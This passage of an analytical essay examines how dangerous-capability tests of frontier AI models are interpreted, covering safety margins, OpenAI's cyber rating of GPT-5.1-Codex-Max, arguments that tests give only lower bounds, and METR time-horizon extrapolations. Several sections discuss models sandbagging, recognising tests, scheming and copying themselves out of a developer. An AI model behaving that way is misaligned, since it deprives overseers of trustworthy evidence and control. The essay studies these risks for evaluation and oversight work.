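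A company can tolerate several false alarms at a level like Google's alert threshold, where responding takes little effort. But it could not expect its managers to keep listening if it halted a product launch several times over false alarms. The objection is therefore strongest against wide margins that trigger disruptive responses.

### Harder and more direct tests

If the dispute is about how to fill the gap between an easy test and a dangerous act, evaluators could try to narrow the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor have moved in this direction. *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, includes an April 2026 project for evaluating AI on long, messy tasks and an August 2026 report, based on two case studies, that AI agents cannot yet do open-ended AI research.

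In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, Luca Righetti (2024) imagined the head of an AI company whose model does very well on biology questions. Sceptics reply that anyone could look up the answers, so the company commissions questions that are hard to answer with a web search. When a model matches doctoral students on those, as the UK's AI Safety Institute had already found, sceptics say that real laboratory work also requires fixing failed procedures. If a later model can do that, they say that a novice would not know what to ask it. Righetti objected that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, and the company responds by writing a slightly harder test. He warned that by 2025 or 2026 models might match experts on every existing test while decision-makers still considered the evidence too weak to justify costly action.

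Righetti proposed working backwards from a test that would convince them. In his hypothetical "gold standard", non-experts would try to carry out a complete laboratory project with a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI mentor and half only the internet. Each would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory equipped like a garage, and would organise everything else alone. He expected the design to need changes for ethical and practical reasons. He mainly wanted people to agree beforehand on some tests realistic enough that a pass would clearly justify action.

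That agreement would not be easy to reach. Righetti asked whether a 5% success rate among participants would be alarming enough, or whether it would take 50%, which raises Rudner's question of how serious a mistake would be. Defenders of a margin can also reply that a trial on this scale would be slow, like the 153-person laboratory trial, and that developers would still have to project from its result to newer models. Elicitation also remains a problem. Righetti mentions one comparison of protocol troubleshooting in which only the human experts could use tools.

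### The dispute over GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Fifteen months after Righetti's essay, OpenAI had to decide what to conclude when a model passes most of the available tests. Its framework rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating an entire operation against a reasonably well-defended target. The company ran three tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The percentages below come from an analysis of the results by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new AI models.

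| Test | Result | Limitation noted by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level capture the flag | 76% | Isolated skills and pre-scripted attack routes |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting real flaws in web applications) | 80% | Web applications only |
| Cyber Range (multi-step attacks on simulated networks) | 6 of 8 scenarios passed, 1 partly | No active defenders, and less clutter than in a real network |

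Earlier models had scored 50% and 53% on the first two. Because of the limitations, OpenAI considered excelling on all three tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. Its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews this evidence, found that the model did not meet the criteria. It also recommended harder cyber tests, faster investment in safeguards and more attention to whether outside testers were drawing out the model's full ability.

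Mowshowitz objected that a model which excels at every test should count as at least High, and that anyone who disagrees needs harder tests. He thought the partial pass should count as well. OpenAI had marked it down because the model solved only part of the planned route and got through by exploiting a misconfiguration the designers had not intended. A real attacker would be happy with an unintended way in. But the result is weaker evidence that the model could have completed the planned route, so how to score it depends on whether the test is meant to measure getting in by any means or completing that route.

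OpenAI had a better case than Mowshowitz's dilemma suggests, because the model had not excelled on every test by OpenAI's own standard. The model failed the most sophisticated network scenario, and OpenAI judged its CVE-Bench results too inconsistent for large-scale operations, in which even occasional mistakes can expose an attacker. METR, which assessed the same model for other risks, reported that benchmarks tend to overestimate real-world ability in the areas it studies. Still, if passing these tests is only a necessary condition for being dangerous, no score on them could have shown that the model was dangerous. The advisory group partly accepted Mowshowitz's objection when it asked for harder tests.

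Outside testing gave OpenAI some support, though less than it first appears to. Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 9 of 17 medium ones and none of the 6 hard ones, about the same as the earlier GPT-5 or slightly worse. If each challenge counts as one independent attempt, failing all six hard ones is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 39%. Irregular also did not make full use of compaction, which lets the model continue a task after it has filled its working memory. OpenAI credited compaction with much of the improvement in its own tests.

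A defender of the margin would say that OpenAI should have applied the High safeguards anyway, particularly since it expected models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI followed that reasoning in biology, where it treated the model as High, as it had ChatGPT agent, but in cybersecurity it waited for proof. Attack and defence often look very similar in cybersecurity, as OpenAI observed, and a false alarm there could block many legitimate users, though OpenAI did not give this as its reason for treating the two areas differently.

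Harder tests do not remove the need for such decisions, because models improve and start to pass those tests too. OpenAI introduced Cyber Range in April 2025, expanded it from two scenarios to five in August and added four more in November. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed two of those four scenarios and part of another at its first evaluation.

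## The case that early tests cannot support any upper bound

In two papers from late 2024, Barnett and Thiergart, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that a test can show that a model has a capability but cannot show that it lacks one. Supporters and opponents of a pessimistic margin both treat a test result as a measurement of what a model can do, but Barnett and Thiergart think it measures only part of that. If they are right, adding a margin to the result gives developers false comfort, because the result is not an upper bound.

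Suppose evaluators measure a success rate m, and c is the highest rate anyone could get from the model. Leaving sampling error aside, the test shows that c is at least m. A developer who multiplies m by a safety factor k is protected only if c is no more than k × m, and the test gives no information about whether it is. If m is zero, k × m is also zero. Even the 14% bound from the twenty failed attempts applies only to the set-up those evaluators used.

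Barnett and Thiergart give an example from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of the flaws of one common type. After a project called Naptime gave it better supporting software, the same model exploited 71% of them on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A developer who had measured 5% and applied a threefold margin would have prepared for 15%. Gains from better use of a model have come more gradually on other benchmarks, but nobody could have told from the original 5% that this one would be different.

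### Misuse by people and models acting alone

Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about testing an existing model for misuse. Evaluators then only need to know what attackers could get the model to do, which may be well below its full ability. If evaluators are reliably better than attackers at finding dangerous uses, their failure to find any is good evidence that attackers would fail too.

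In practice, evaluators need advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, or permission to train it further on the harmful task. The developer must also prevent theft of the model, because a thief would gain the same advantages. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, attackers have roughly the same advantages as the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform amateurs, but perhaps not a state with specialist staff and secret methods. They thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes to harm or failed to draw out the models' full abilities.

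The objection is much stronger for a model that might act against its developer's wishes. Evaluators would then have to find every ability the model itself could use. The model might also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. Further training can expose a hidden skill if people have examples of it to train on, but they have no examples of an undiscovered type of software flaw. Evaluators can also stage an opportunity to misbehave and see whether the model takes it. If it doesn't, they learn little, because the model may have recognised the test.

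### The assumptions behind a claim of safety

In *Declare and Justify* (2024), the earlier of the two papers, Barnett and Thiergart ask developers to state and defend the assumptions that connect a test result to a claim of safety. The table lists the main assumptions the two papers discuss, with a way to check each.

| Assumption | What must be true | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing models** | | |
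| Threats | Evaluators have considered every serious route to harm | Outsiders can look for missing routes, but cannot prove the list complete |
| Proxy tasks | A model that fails the proxy task would also fail the harmful one | Compare proxy results with results on more realistic tasks |
| Elicitation | Evaluators get as much from the model as an attacker, or the model itself, could | Ask rival teams to beat the evaluators' score |
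| **Future models** | | |
| Precursor tests | The tests detect the precursor capability whenever a model has it | Check the proxy tasks and elicitation, as above |
| Necessity | No model can gain the dangerous capability without the precursor | One counterexample disproves it, but no number of examples proves it |
| Gap | Developers test often enough to see the precursor before the danger arrives | Measure the gap in earlier models and see whether it is stable |
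| Inputs | Developers track everything that improves models, including better algorithms and tools | Compare predicted and actual gains from each change |
| Forecasts | Developers can predict roughly when capabilities will arrive | Score their forecasts over several generations of models |

Barnett and Thiergart think that developers could, with enough effort, defend their assumptions about existing models when the danger is misuse. They see no way to do this when the danger is a model acting on its own, and they think assumptions about future models cannot currently be justified. A developer could score its forecasts, for example, but a dangerous model may be only a few generations away, too soon to build a track record.

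### Whether a warning ability must come first

Barnett and Thiergart point out that Anthropic's first policy and Google DeepMind's framework explicitly relied on a gap between a precursor capability and the dangerous one, while OpenAI's framework and Anthropic's later policy relied on one implicitly.

Pistillo and Stix (2024) set out the case for expecting a warning in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*. They define precursors as "but for" skills, simpler abilities without which the dangerous act is impossible. To break into a vault, for example, a thief needs locksmithing skills, which in turn require good hand-eye coordination. The idea comes from event trees, which nuclear engineers use to trace how an accident could unfold. Pistillo and Stix want developers to report each precursor to a government AI safety institute when they first detect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus*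 (2025) goes further and proposes replacing each company's own capability thresholds with a standard list of precursors.

To treat a missing precursor ability as proof of safety, a developer would have to show that every route to the harm depends on it. A thief who cannot pick locks might still get into a vault by bribing a guard. Likewise, a model might reach a dangerous result by a route that evaluators did not test, or help a person who already has the skill that the model lacks. Barnett and Thiergart add that models learn from different material than people do. A language model also trained on genetic data, for example, might notice biological threats that human experts would miss.

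A precursor can also be necessary and still give no warning. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this could happen. In the first, the dangerous capability follows the precursor so quickly that it appears before the next scheduled test. Testing more often or leaving a wider margin would solve this. In the second, a separate factor, such as a better training method, produces both capabilities at once, and no testing schedule would help.

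Some direct evidence on timing comes from very small models. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 of them that differed only in their random starting point, and recorded when each learned to continue a repeated sequence. A simpler mechanism, which lets a model use the word just before the current one, formed first in all 30. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps before the ability appeared, about 15% of the run. The simpler mechanism also came first in seven series of publicly available models from three families.

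However, the length of the warning depended on the training settings. Halving the number of examples the model saw at each step made the warning 2.35 times as long. Howe found that the warning stayed close to a fixed proportion of the time the capability took to appear, so a developer who expected a warning of a fixed number of steps could have been badly wrong after changing the settings.

The precursor also gave false alarms. In an artificial language where the simpler mechanism was useful for other reasons, it appeared in all ten models that Howe, an independent researcher, had prevented from gaining the full ability. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required a second sign, an early change in the model's behaviour. Howe limits the claims to small models and to abilities with a known mechanism. Researchers know of no comparable mechanism to watch for in a model that is learning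 to plan a cyberattack.

### Worst-case risk and what it means for policy

More than a hundred researchers, developers and officials met in Singapore in May 2026 to update *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. The update keeps the earlier conclusion that tests cannot yet rule out a harmful capability. It adds that most evaluations underestimate worst-case risk, because the worst behaviour evaluators observe is typically only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do. It says evaluators can reduce this bias by testing versions that do not refuse requests, giving the model tools, or making small changes to its internal workings, but that established methods still cannot give high-confidence assurances about worst-case risk.

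The Singapore participants' claim is weaker than Barnett and Thiergart's, because they described the methods available in 2026 and called for research to improve them. Barnett and Thiergart think that no amount of extra testing will solve the problem as long as evaluators judge a model only by its behaviour. Both views rule out using today's tests to certify that a model is safe. The UK's AI Safety Institute has taken the same position, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

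Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a developer should act no later than when a test gives a worrying result, and that a reassuring result should not be the main reason for going ahead. They want regulators to make developers declare their assumptions, defend them and submit them to outside review, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Auditors should have the same access to the model as the developer's own staff, including the ability to train it further. Developers should also protect models against theft by insiders and against a model copying itself out of the company. Tests on a finished model may come too late for some dangers, because a misaligned model could cause harm during training or while only the developer's staff are using it.

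Barnett and Thiergart also recommend "conservative red lines", set much lower than they would need to be if tests were reliable. In practice this is a safety margin, but they use it only as a reason to stop earlier and don't treat a model below the line as safe. They worry that once a model crosses a line, commercial pressure will lead the developer to make a quick, incomplete fix or to argue that the science is too immature to justify a halt. They admit they have no adequate answer to what would make advanced AI safe.

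### Bounds that depend on stated assumptions

Defenders of margins can reply that every engineering margin depends on assumptions. An engineer who designs a bridge to carry several times its expected load makes assumptions about the steel and the traffic, and the margin is useful as long as they are roughly right. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) answers Barnett and Thiergart along these lines, suggesting that decision-makers treat test results as lower bounds and keep conservative margins. That alone doesn't meet the objection, because the right margin depends on the gap that the test failed to measure. Bridge builders can test samples of steel, and AI evaluators need an equivalent way to check their assumptions.

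The example of the twenty failures shows how much depends on this. Call a model dangerous if a capable attacker could get it to solve 14% of the hard tasks. If the evaluators drew out its full ability, such a model would fail all twenty attempts only 5% of the time. A model that cannot solve any of the tasks would always fail them. Twenty failures therefore cut the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of 20. Now suppose there is a chance q that the evaluators' set-up was so poor that even a dangerous model would have failed every time. The factor becomes

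1 / (q + 0.05 × (1 − q))

| Chance that the set-up hid the ability | Factor after 20 failures | Highest possible factor, however many failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | No limit |
| 1% | 17 | 100 |
| 10% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 30% | 3.0 | 3.3 |

If evaluators thought there was a 5% chance that the model was dangerous, and a 10% chance that their set-up would hide the danger, twenty failures would lower the first figure to about 0.8%. Thousands more could not bring it below 0.5%. This partly supports the reply, since a failed test can be useful evidence even when an assumption is in doubt. It also supports Barnett and Thiergart, because once the estimate is near 0.5%, only better evidence about the set-up would help. Kaur suggests that every source of evidence should come with a similar calculable ceiling on the confidence it can support, so that reviewers could reject safety arguments that exceed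 it. Kaur is unsure whether this would work for real arguments, which mix numbers with qualitative judgements.

Developers can estimate the chance that their test set-up was poor for some kinds of misuse by asking rival teams to beat their evaluators' scores and recording how often outsiders later get much more from a model. If the developer also keeps the model secure, and the attackers of concern are amateurs following a well-understood route, a bound that depends on these assumptions can reasonably guide a decision about release. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) takes a similar approach. It estimates uplift with a deliberately simple model whose parameters are very uncertain, on the grounds that an uncertain model is usually more helpful than none.

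In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind explicitly makes one such assumption about future models, that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, data and research effort, though not necessarily with time. It cites evidence from other technologies and from AI, where it found very few cases of a model going from chance to near-perfect performance on a task in one step. It says its approach could handle some surprises, provided they are not too large, too frequent or too general. Google DeepMind accepts that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that adequate protection would cost too much if progress were completely unpredictable.

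A defence like this gives critics something specific to challenge, but it covers only general capabilities. A developer relying on a particular precursor would still need evidence that it appears before the dangerous capability, and evidence of how large the gap is.

The reply is weakest where a model might hide its abilities. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities it would need to pursue hidden aims. The reviewers wrote three opposing arguments. In one, they objected that the company had not shown that the model wasn't sandbagging, that its tests of whether the model understood its own situation were narrow, and that its tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Drawing on experience in safety-critical industries, they added that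 behavioural tests of a model whose workings are unknown could not alone justify a high-stakes release. They wrote this argument to challenge the company's case, so it is not a balanced verdict, but the company would still have to defend the assumptions it questions.

Past results are little help in estimating the chance of sandbagging, because a model that hid an ability would be recorded as lacking it. Researchers can train a model to hide a known skill and see how often evaluators find it. But to apply that detection rate to other models, they would have to assume that a model that learned to hide a skill during ordinary training would be about as easy to catch.

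## Whether success on easy tasks predicts success on hard ones

The 14% upper bound in the hypothetical evaluation used only the twenty hard tasks. If success falls in some regular way as tasks get harder, the model's success rates of 90% on easy tasks and 40% on medium ones also help predict its rate on hard ones. Suppose the step from medium to hard is as big as the step from easy to medium. One simple rule is that each step divides the odds of success by the same number. The odds then fall from 9:1 on easy tasks to 2:3 on medium ones and about 1:20 on hard ones, a success rate of 4.7%. Another rule treats a task as a chain of small parts that must all go right, with the chain growing by the same factor at each step. This rule gives a success rate of 0.03% on hard tasks. Twenty failures in a row would be unsurprising at either rate.

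Researchers have applied both rules to METR's measurements of AI agents on tasks that take humans from a few seconds to more than 20 hours.

### Different curves through the same measurements

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method. They gave agents software and research tasks, recorded how long skilled people needed for each, and fitted a logistic curve to each agent's successes and failures:

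p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

The log odds of success, log(p / (1 − p)), equal β × (log h − log t), where p is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled human needs, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a given β, the chance of success depends only on the ratio of h to t. A model with a one-hour horizon has the same chance on a four-hour task as a model with the same β and a five-hour horizon has on a 20-hour task.

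METR estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, has a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so β = ln 4 / ln(162/30), or 0.82. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by about 1.8. A 20-hour task is 7.4 times as long as the 50% horizon, so the curve gives the model a 16% chance of success.

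Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. He supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, measured in the time a human would take. Success then halves with each further horizon length, as a radioactive sample halves with each half-life:

p = 0.5^(t / h)

On Ord's curve, doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of success. Ord suggested that this happens because a long task consists of many subtasks, and an agent that fails any of them fails the whole task. The curve puts the 80% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time, at 32% of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 25%, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max,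 the curve gives an 80% horizon of 52 minutes. METR measured 30 minutes, but its 95% interval runs from 9 to 80 minutes, so the measurement doesn't rule out the curve. For the same model, the curve gives a 0.6% chance of success on a 20-hour task.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026, writing in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not fail at a constant rate. A new analysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which replaces t / h in his formula with (t / h)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The fitted k was below 1 for every model and near 0.6 for most. A Weibull curve with k = 0.67 passes through both of METR's figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

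| Task length | Logistic | Weibull | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 24% | 13% |
| 20 hours | 16% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 1.4% | 0.003% |

The logistic and constant-rate curves are within eight percentage points of each other at 30 minutes but differ 27-fold at 20 hours. Measurement error in the horizon matters less, since METR's 95% interval runs from 75 to 350 minutes and, if the slope stays the same, the logistic curve then gives between 9% and 27% at 20 hours. The logistic and Weibull curves both fit the two measured points exactly but still differ by more than a factor of two. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, though he reports that the logistic curve fits METR's data slightly better.

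New measurements can also change the estimates. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) lists results from METR's later and larger set of tasks, including horizons of 224 and 51 minutes for a model labelled GPT-5.1, apparently the same model. With those figures, the logistic curve gives 17% on a 20-hour task, almost the same as before. The constant-rate curve gives 2.4%, four times its earlier value, so the two estimates now differ by a factor of seven.

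### Ten attempts at two long tasks

METR also tested long tasks directly, using two software projects that it thought would each take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours: a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and a text-based adventure game. The final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max attempted each project twice, and an earlier version attempted each three times. All ten attempts failed, although one got notably further on the stargazing program than GPT-5 had.

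If the attempts were independent, a model with a 16% success rate would fail all ten about 17% of the time. A model with a 0.6% success rate would do so 94% of the time. The failures would therefore favour the constant-rate curve over the logistic one by about 5.5 to 1. That is some evidence, though a forecaster who initially preferred the logistic curve could reasonably keep it.

But attempts at the same task are far from independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome. They would expect roughly 60%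 if runs were independent.

In the extreme case, a model either always or never solves a given task, so METR's ten attempts amount to two observations. Under the logistic curve, the model would then fail both projects 70% of the time, and the evidence would favor the constant-rate curve by only 1.4 to 1. METR's staff also scored these projects by hand, whereas its curves come from automatically scored tasks. Eight more 20-hour projects with one attempt each would have distinguished the curves better than eight more attempts at the same two projects.

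### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

Differences between tasks can also explain why success falls more slowly than Ord first proposed. Suppose a model has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 40 minutes on half of the tasks and 20 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 79% on 30-minute tasks and 49% on tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes, which nearly matches GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. On 20-hour tasks, it almost never succeeds where its half-life is 40 minutes and succeeds half the time where its half-life is 20 hours, so its average is 25%, higher than any of the three curves in the table.

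Ord had pointed out in a 2025 footnote that a mixture like this would make the failure rate appear to decline. Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β no greater than 1 could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, provided that the rates differ between tasks in the right way. β is no greater than 1 whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max meets this condition, and Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The logistic curve can therefore describe a model's average success while the constant-rate curve describes its success on each task.

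A 16% average success rate on 20-hour attacks could mean that a model has a 16% chance at each attack, or that it reliably succeeds at about one in six and fails at the others. A developer worried about one particular 20-hour attack therefore cannot tell from its length how likely the model is to succeed at it.

Zhao used repeated runs to test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, models should succeed in both of two runs at a one-hour task as often as they succeed in one run at a two-hour task, because doubling the length squares the chance of success. In METR's original data, double successes were more common than single successes on tasks twice as long for all five of the strongest models. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means the chance of failing a task grows faster than its length. Either mistakes compound as the work goes on, or tasks get harder for AI agents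 faster than they get longer for people. The result is less secure in METR's newer data, where it held for three of the five strong models that Zhao could test in the same way, and for none of ten when Zhao used only tasks on which people had been timed.

Zhao found no model for which the data showed a declining failure rate within tasks, so the pattern that led Ord to revise his model may have been a mixture effect. Evaluators would have to test the same task at several lengths to settle the question, and METR's data do not include such tests. If Zhao's result for the original data holds within tasks, evaluators who test a shortened version of an attack and scale up with the half-life rule will overestimate the model's chance of completing the full attack.

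Other work from 2026 further supports the idea of a single scale of difficulty. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gave each agent one number for ability and each task one number for difficulty, and made success depend on the difference between them, as METR's curve does. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the fitted scores gave the success the higher probability about 94% of the time. The researchers had already used these results to fit the scores, so the comparison doesn't test a prediction about harder tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) cites Liu and colleagues' finding that difficulty fitted in this way rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take, as METR assumes.

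A scale built on one kind of work may not apply to another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that require a model to operate a computer visually are 40 to 100 times shorter. A model with a two-hour software horizon might therefore have a horizon of one to three minutes on screen-based work. An attack that involves both kinds of work could be much harder for the model than one would expect from the total time a human would need.

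### Easy failures that raise the estimate for hard tasks

In March 2026, METR published a note on how much its horizons depend on modelling choices. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, but it sometimes failed tasks that take people less than 15 minutes. In one experiment, METR's researcher changed all the results on those short tasks to successes and fitted the curve again. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell to nine hours.

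The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. Under a steep curve, a strong model has almost no chance of failing a very short task, so a few such failures make the fitted curve much shallower. A shallower curve lowers the expected success rate on short tasks and raises it on long ones. Based on METR's figures, the estimated chance of success on a 40-hour task is about 33% with the real record and about 20% with the improved one. An evaluator who extrapolates the curve far beyond the longest tasks can therefore rate a model as more dangerous because it made careless mistakes on trivial ones.

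No task in METR's set takes longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the long end of the curve. METR had also just fixed an error in its fitting procedure that made slopes too shallow, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. When its researcher fitted other reasonable curves to Opus 4.6's results, the 50% horizon varied about 1.5-fold and the 80% horizon about twofold.

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and checked it against the removed family. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model performed best. Most of the others, including the original logistic and the Weibull, did about equally well. This check mainly covers task lengths similar to those still in the data, so a curve can do well and still be wrong about much longer tasks.

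The recorded task lengths are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of its researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length was overestimated. Correcting for this would lower Opus 4.6's horizon by perhaps 25% to 40%, though METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain.

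METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these modelling choices. When it left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of a few AI research tasks on which the model did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post, points out that only 14 tasks in METR's original set had estimated lengths between one and four hours, where the best models' horizons fell in 2025. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon is in that range.

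Most of METR's alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon and many raise the 80% horizon, which would make the curve steeper and reduce the estimate for very long tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, disagrees about the 80% horizons, which he thinks are about ten times too long. He thinks METR's curve describes a task of typical difficulty for its length, but unusually hard tasks lower the average success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. He says his own ranges are too narrow because he did not have all the raw data and so treated the human times as exact.

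### Predicting from smaller models

Another way to anticipate success on hard tasks is to test weaker models and extend the trend to a stronger one. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described an early success with this method. OpenAI used training runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to closely predict how often the finished model would solve a set of short programming problems. The forecast left out the hardest problems. The method doesn't work for problems that small models never solve, since there is no trend to extend.

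The same report described a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which the trend reversed. It asks whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how the bet turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this task than smaller ones, so anyone who extended that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) used the term "emergent abilities" for skills that appear in larger models but not small ones, and that small models' results do not predict. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of these jumps result from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 20 steps and counts as correct only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time scores about 1%, at 90% it scores 12%, and at 95% it scores 36%. The model improves steadily at each step, but its score appears to jump suddenly. A score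 that gave credit for each correct step would show the steady improvement.

Their point is useful to forecasters, but the jump can still be dangerous. If an attack works only when every step works, the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters for safety. To forecast it from the smoother score, evaluators need to know how many steps the attack has, and small errors in the success rate for each step compound over many steps. Ord's constant-rate curve works the same way, but it uses human time instead of the number of steps.

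Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict abilities before they appeared by training small models further on the task of interest. This extra training made the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and the researchers used the shift to estimate when larger models would show it without the extra training. In some cases they could predict an ability that their small models did not yet have, though only for somewhat larger models. Applying the method to a dangerous task requires training examples of that task, which evaluators may not have or may not want to create.

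Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) collected published data on how performance on particular tasks changes as models grow. They found that performance followed a predictable trend in only a minority of cases, and seemingly minor changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. OpenAI's success with GPT-4 is therefore a poor guide to how well such forecasts work in general.

### Predicting from general benchmarks

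Forecasters can also use a model's results on ordinary benchmarks to predict how well it will do on longer, agentic tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) combined the benchmark scores of many public models into a few measures of general ability. They reported that they could use these measures and the results of weaker models to predict several supposedly emergent abilities and GPT-4's performance as an agent.

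Donahue describes a later study in which Ho and colleagues estimated each model's general ability from many benchmarks and used it to predict METR's time horizons. On models they had left out of the calculation, ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with typically 62% for a single benchmark. Pooling many easy or medium tests therefore predicted time horizons better than relying on one.

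In April 2026, Donahue applied the same approach to Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model that METR had not yet measured. A line through the 14 most recent models gave a horizon of about 16 hours. The method looked accurate within that group, with a typical error of about 9% when Donahue left out one model at a time. But Mythos scored about ten points higher on the ability scale than any of them. Donahue also fitted six kinds of curve to a larger group of 19 models. All six matched the existing models closely, but their forecasts for Mythos ranged from 7.7 to 27.1 hours.

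METR added an early version of Mythos to its page in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The model had reached that limit, so METR's measurement cannot show whether a forecast of 16 hours or one of 27 was closer.

### Partial credit for unsolved tasks

Even if a model never finishes a task, evaluators can record how far it gets. Phuong and colleagues, whose 2024 tests of Gemini models are described earlier, tried two methods of estimating a success rate from this partial progress.

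In the milestone method, evaluators divide the task into stages, measure how often the model completes each stage when all earlier ones are already done, and multiply the rates together. A model that completes each of five stages 30% of the time has an estimated success rate of 0.24% on the whole task. At that rate, evaluators would need more than 1,200 attempts at the whole task to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. They could get a rough estimate from 20 attempts at each stage, or 100 in all.

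The other method measures how much help the model gets from an expert. At difficult points the model suggests several next actions, and the expert picks the best. Evaluators then lower the estimated success rate because the model might have chosen differently on its own. If the expert picks from four suggestions ten times, and evaluators assume the model would have made each choice a quarter of the time, the estimated success rate is about one in a million. The true rate could be much higher, because two or three of the four suggestions may have been good enough.

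Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) found that both methods gave steadier estimates than counting complete successes. However, the milestone method underestimated the true success rate on many tasks, and the expert method underestimated it even more severely, on every task they tried.

The milestone method can underestimate a model's success rate, as an invented case shows. Suppose a model understands a problem in half its attempts. When it does, it completes each of four stages 90% of the time, and when it doesn't, 10% of the time. Its true success rate is 33%. If evaluators restart the model at the beginning of each stage, it has to understand the problem again every time, so they measure 50% at each stage and multiply to get 6%, about a fifth of the true rate.

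For a dangerous capability, this bias increases the risk of a miss. An evaluator who reports 6% as a best estimate, or treats it as an upper bound, would put this model below a 10% threshold when its true success rate is above 30%. Milestones are safer to use for finding the stage that stops a model. If a model reliably completes four stages but never the fifth, evaluators know which skill to test more thoroughly and to watch in later models. However, the product of the rates is then zero, so they still have to interpret a run of failures.

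### When easy tasks have been informative

Short extrapolations have worked better than long ones. For eight-hour tasks, about three times the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the three curves in the table predict success rates from 13% to 29%. For 40-hour tasks, their predictions differ almost 3,000-fold. A developer with a 10% threshold can therefore use the eight-hour estimate, since all three curves put the model above the threshold. For 20-hour tasks, only the logistic curve does, so the result depends on which curve the developer uses.

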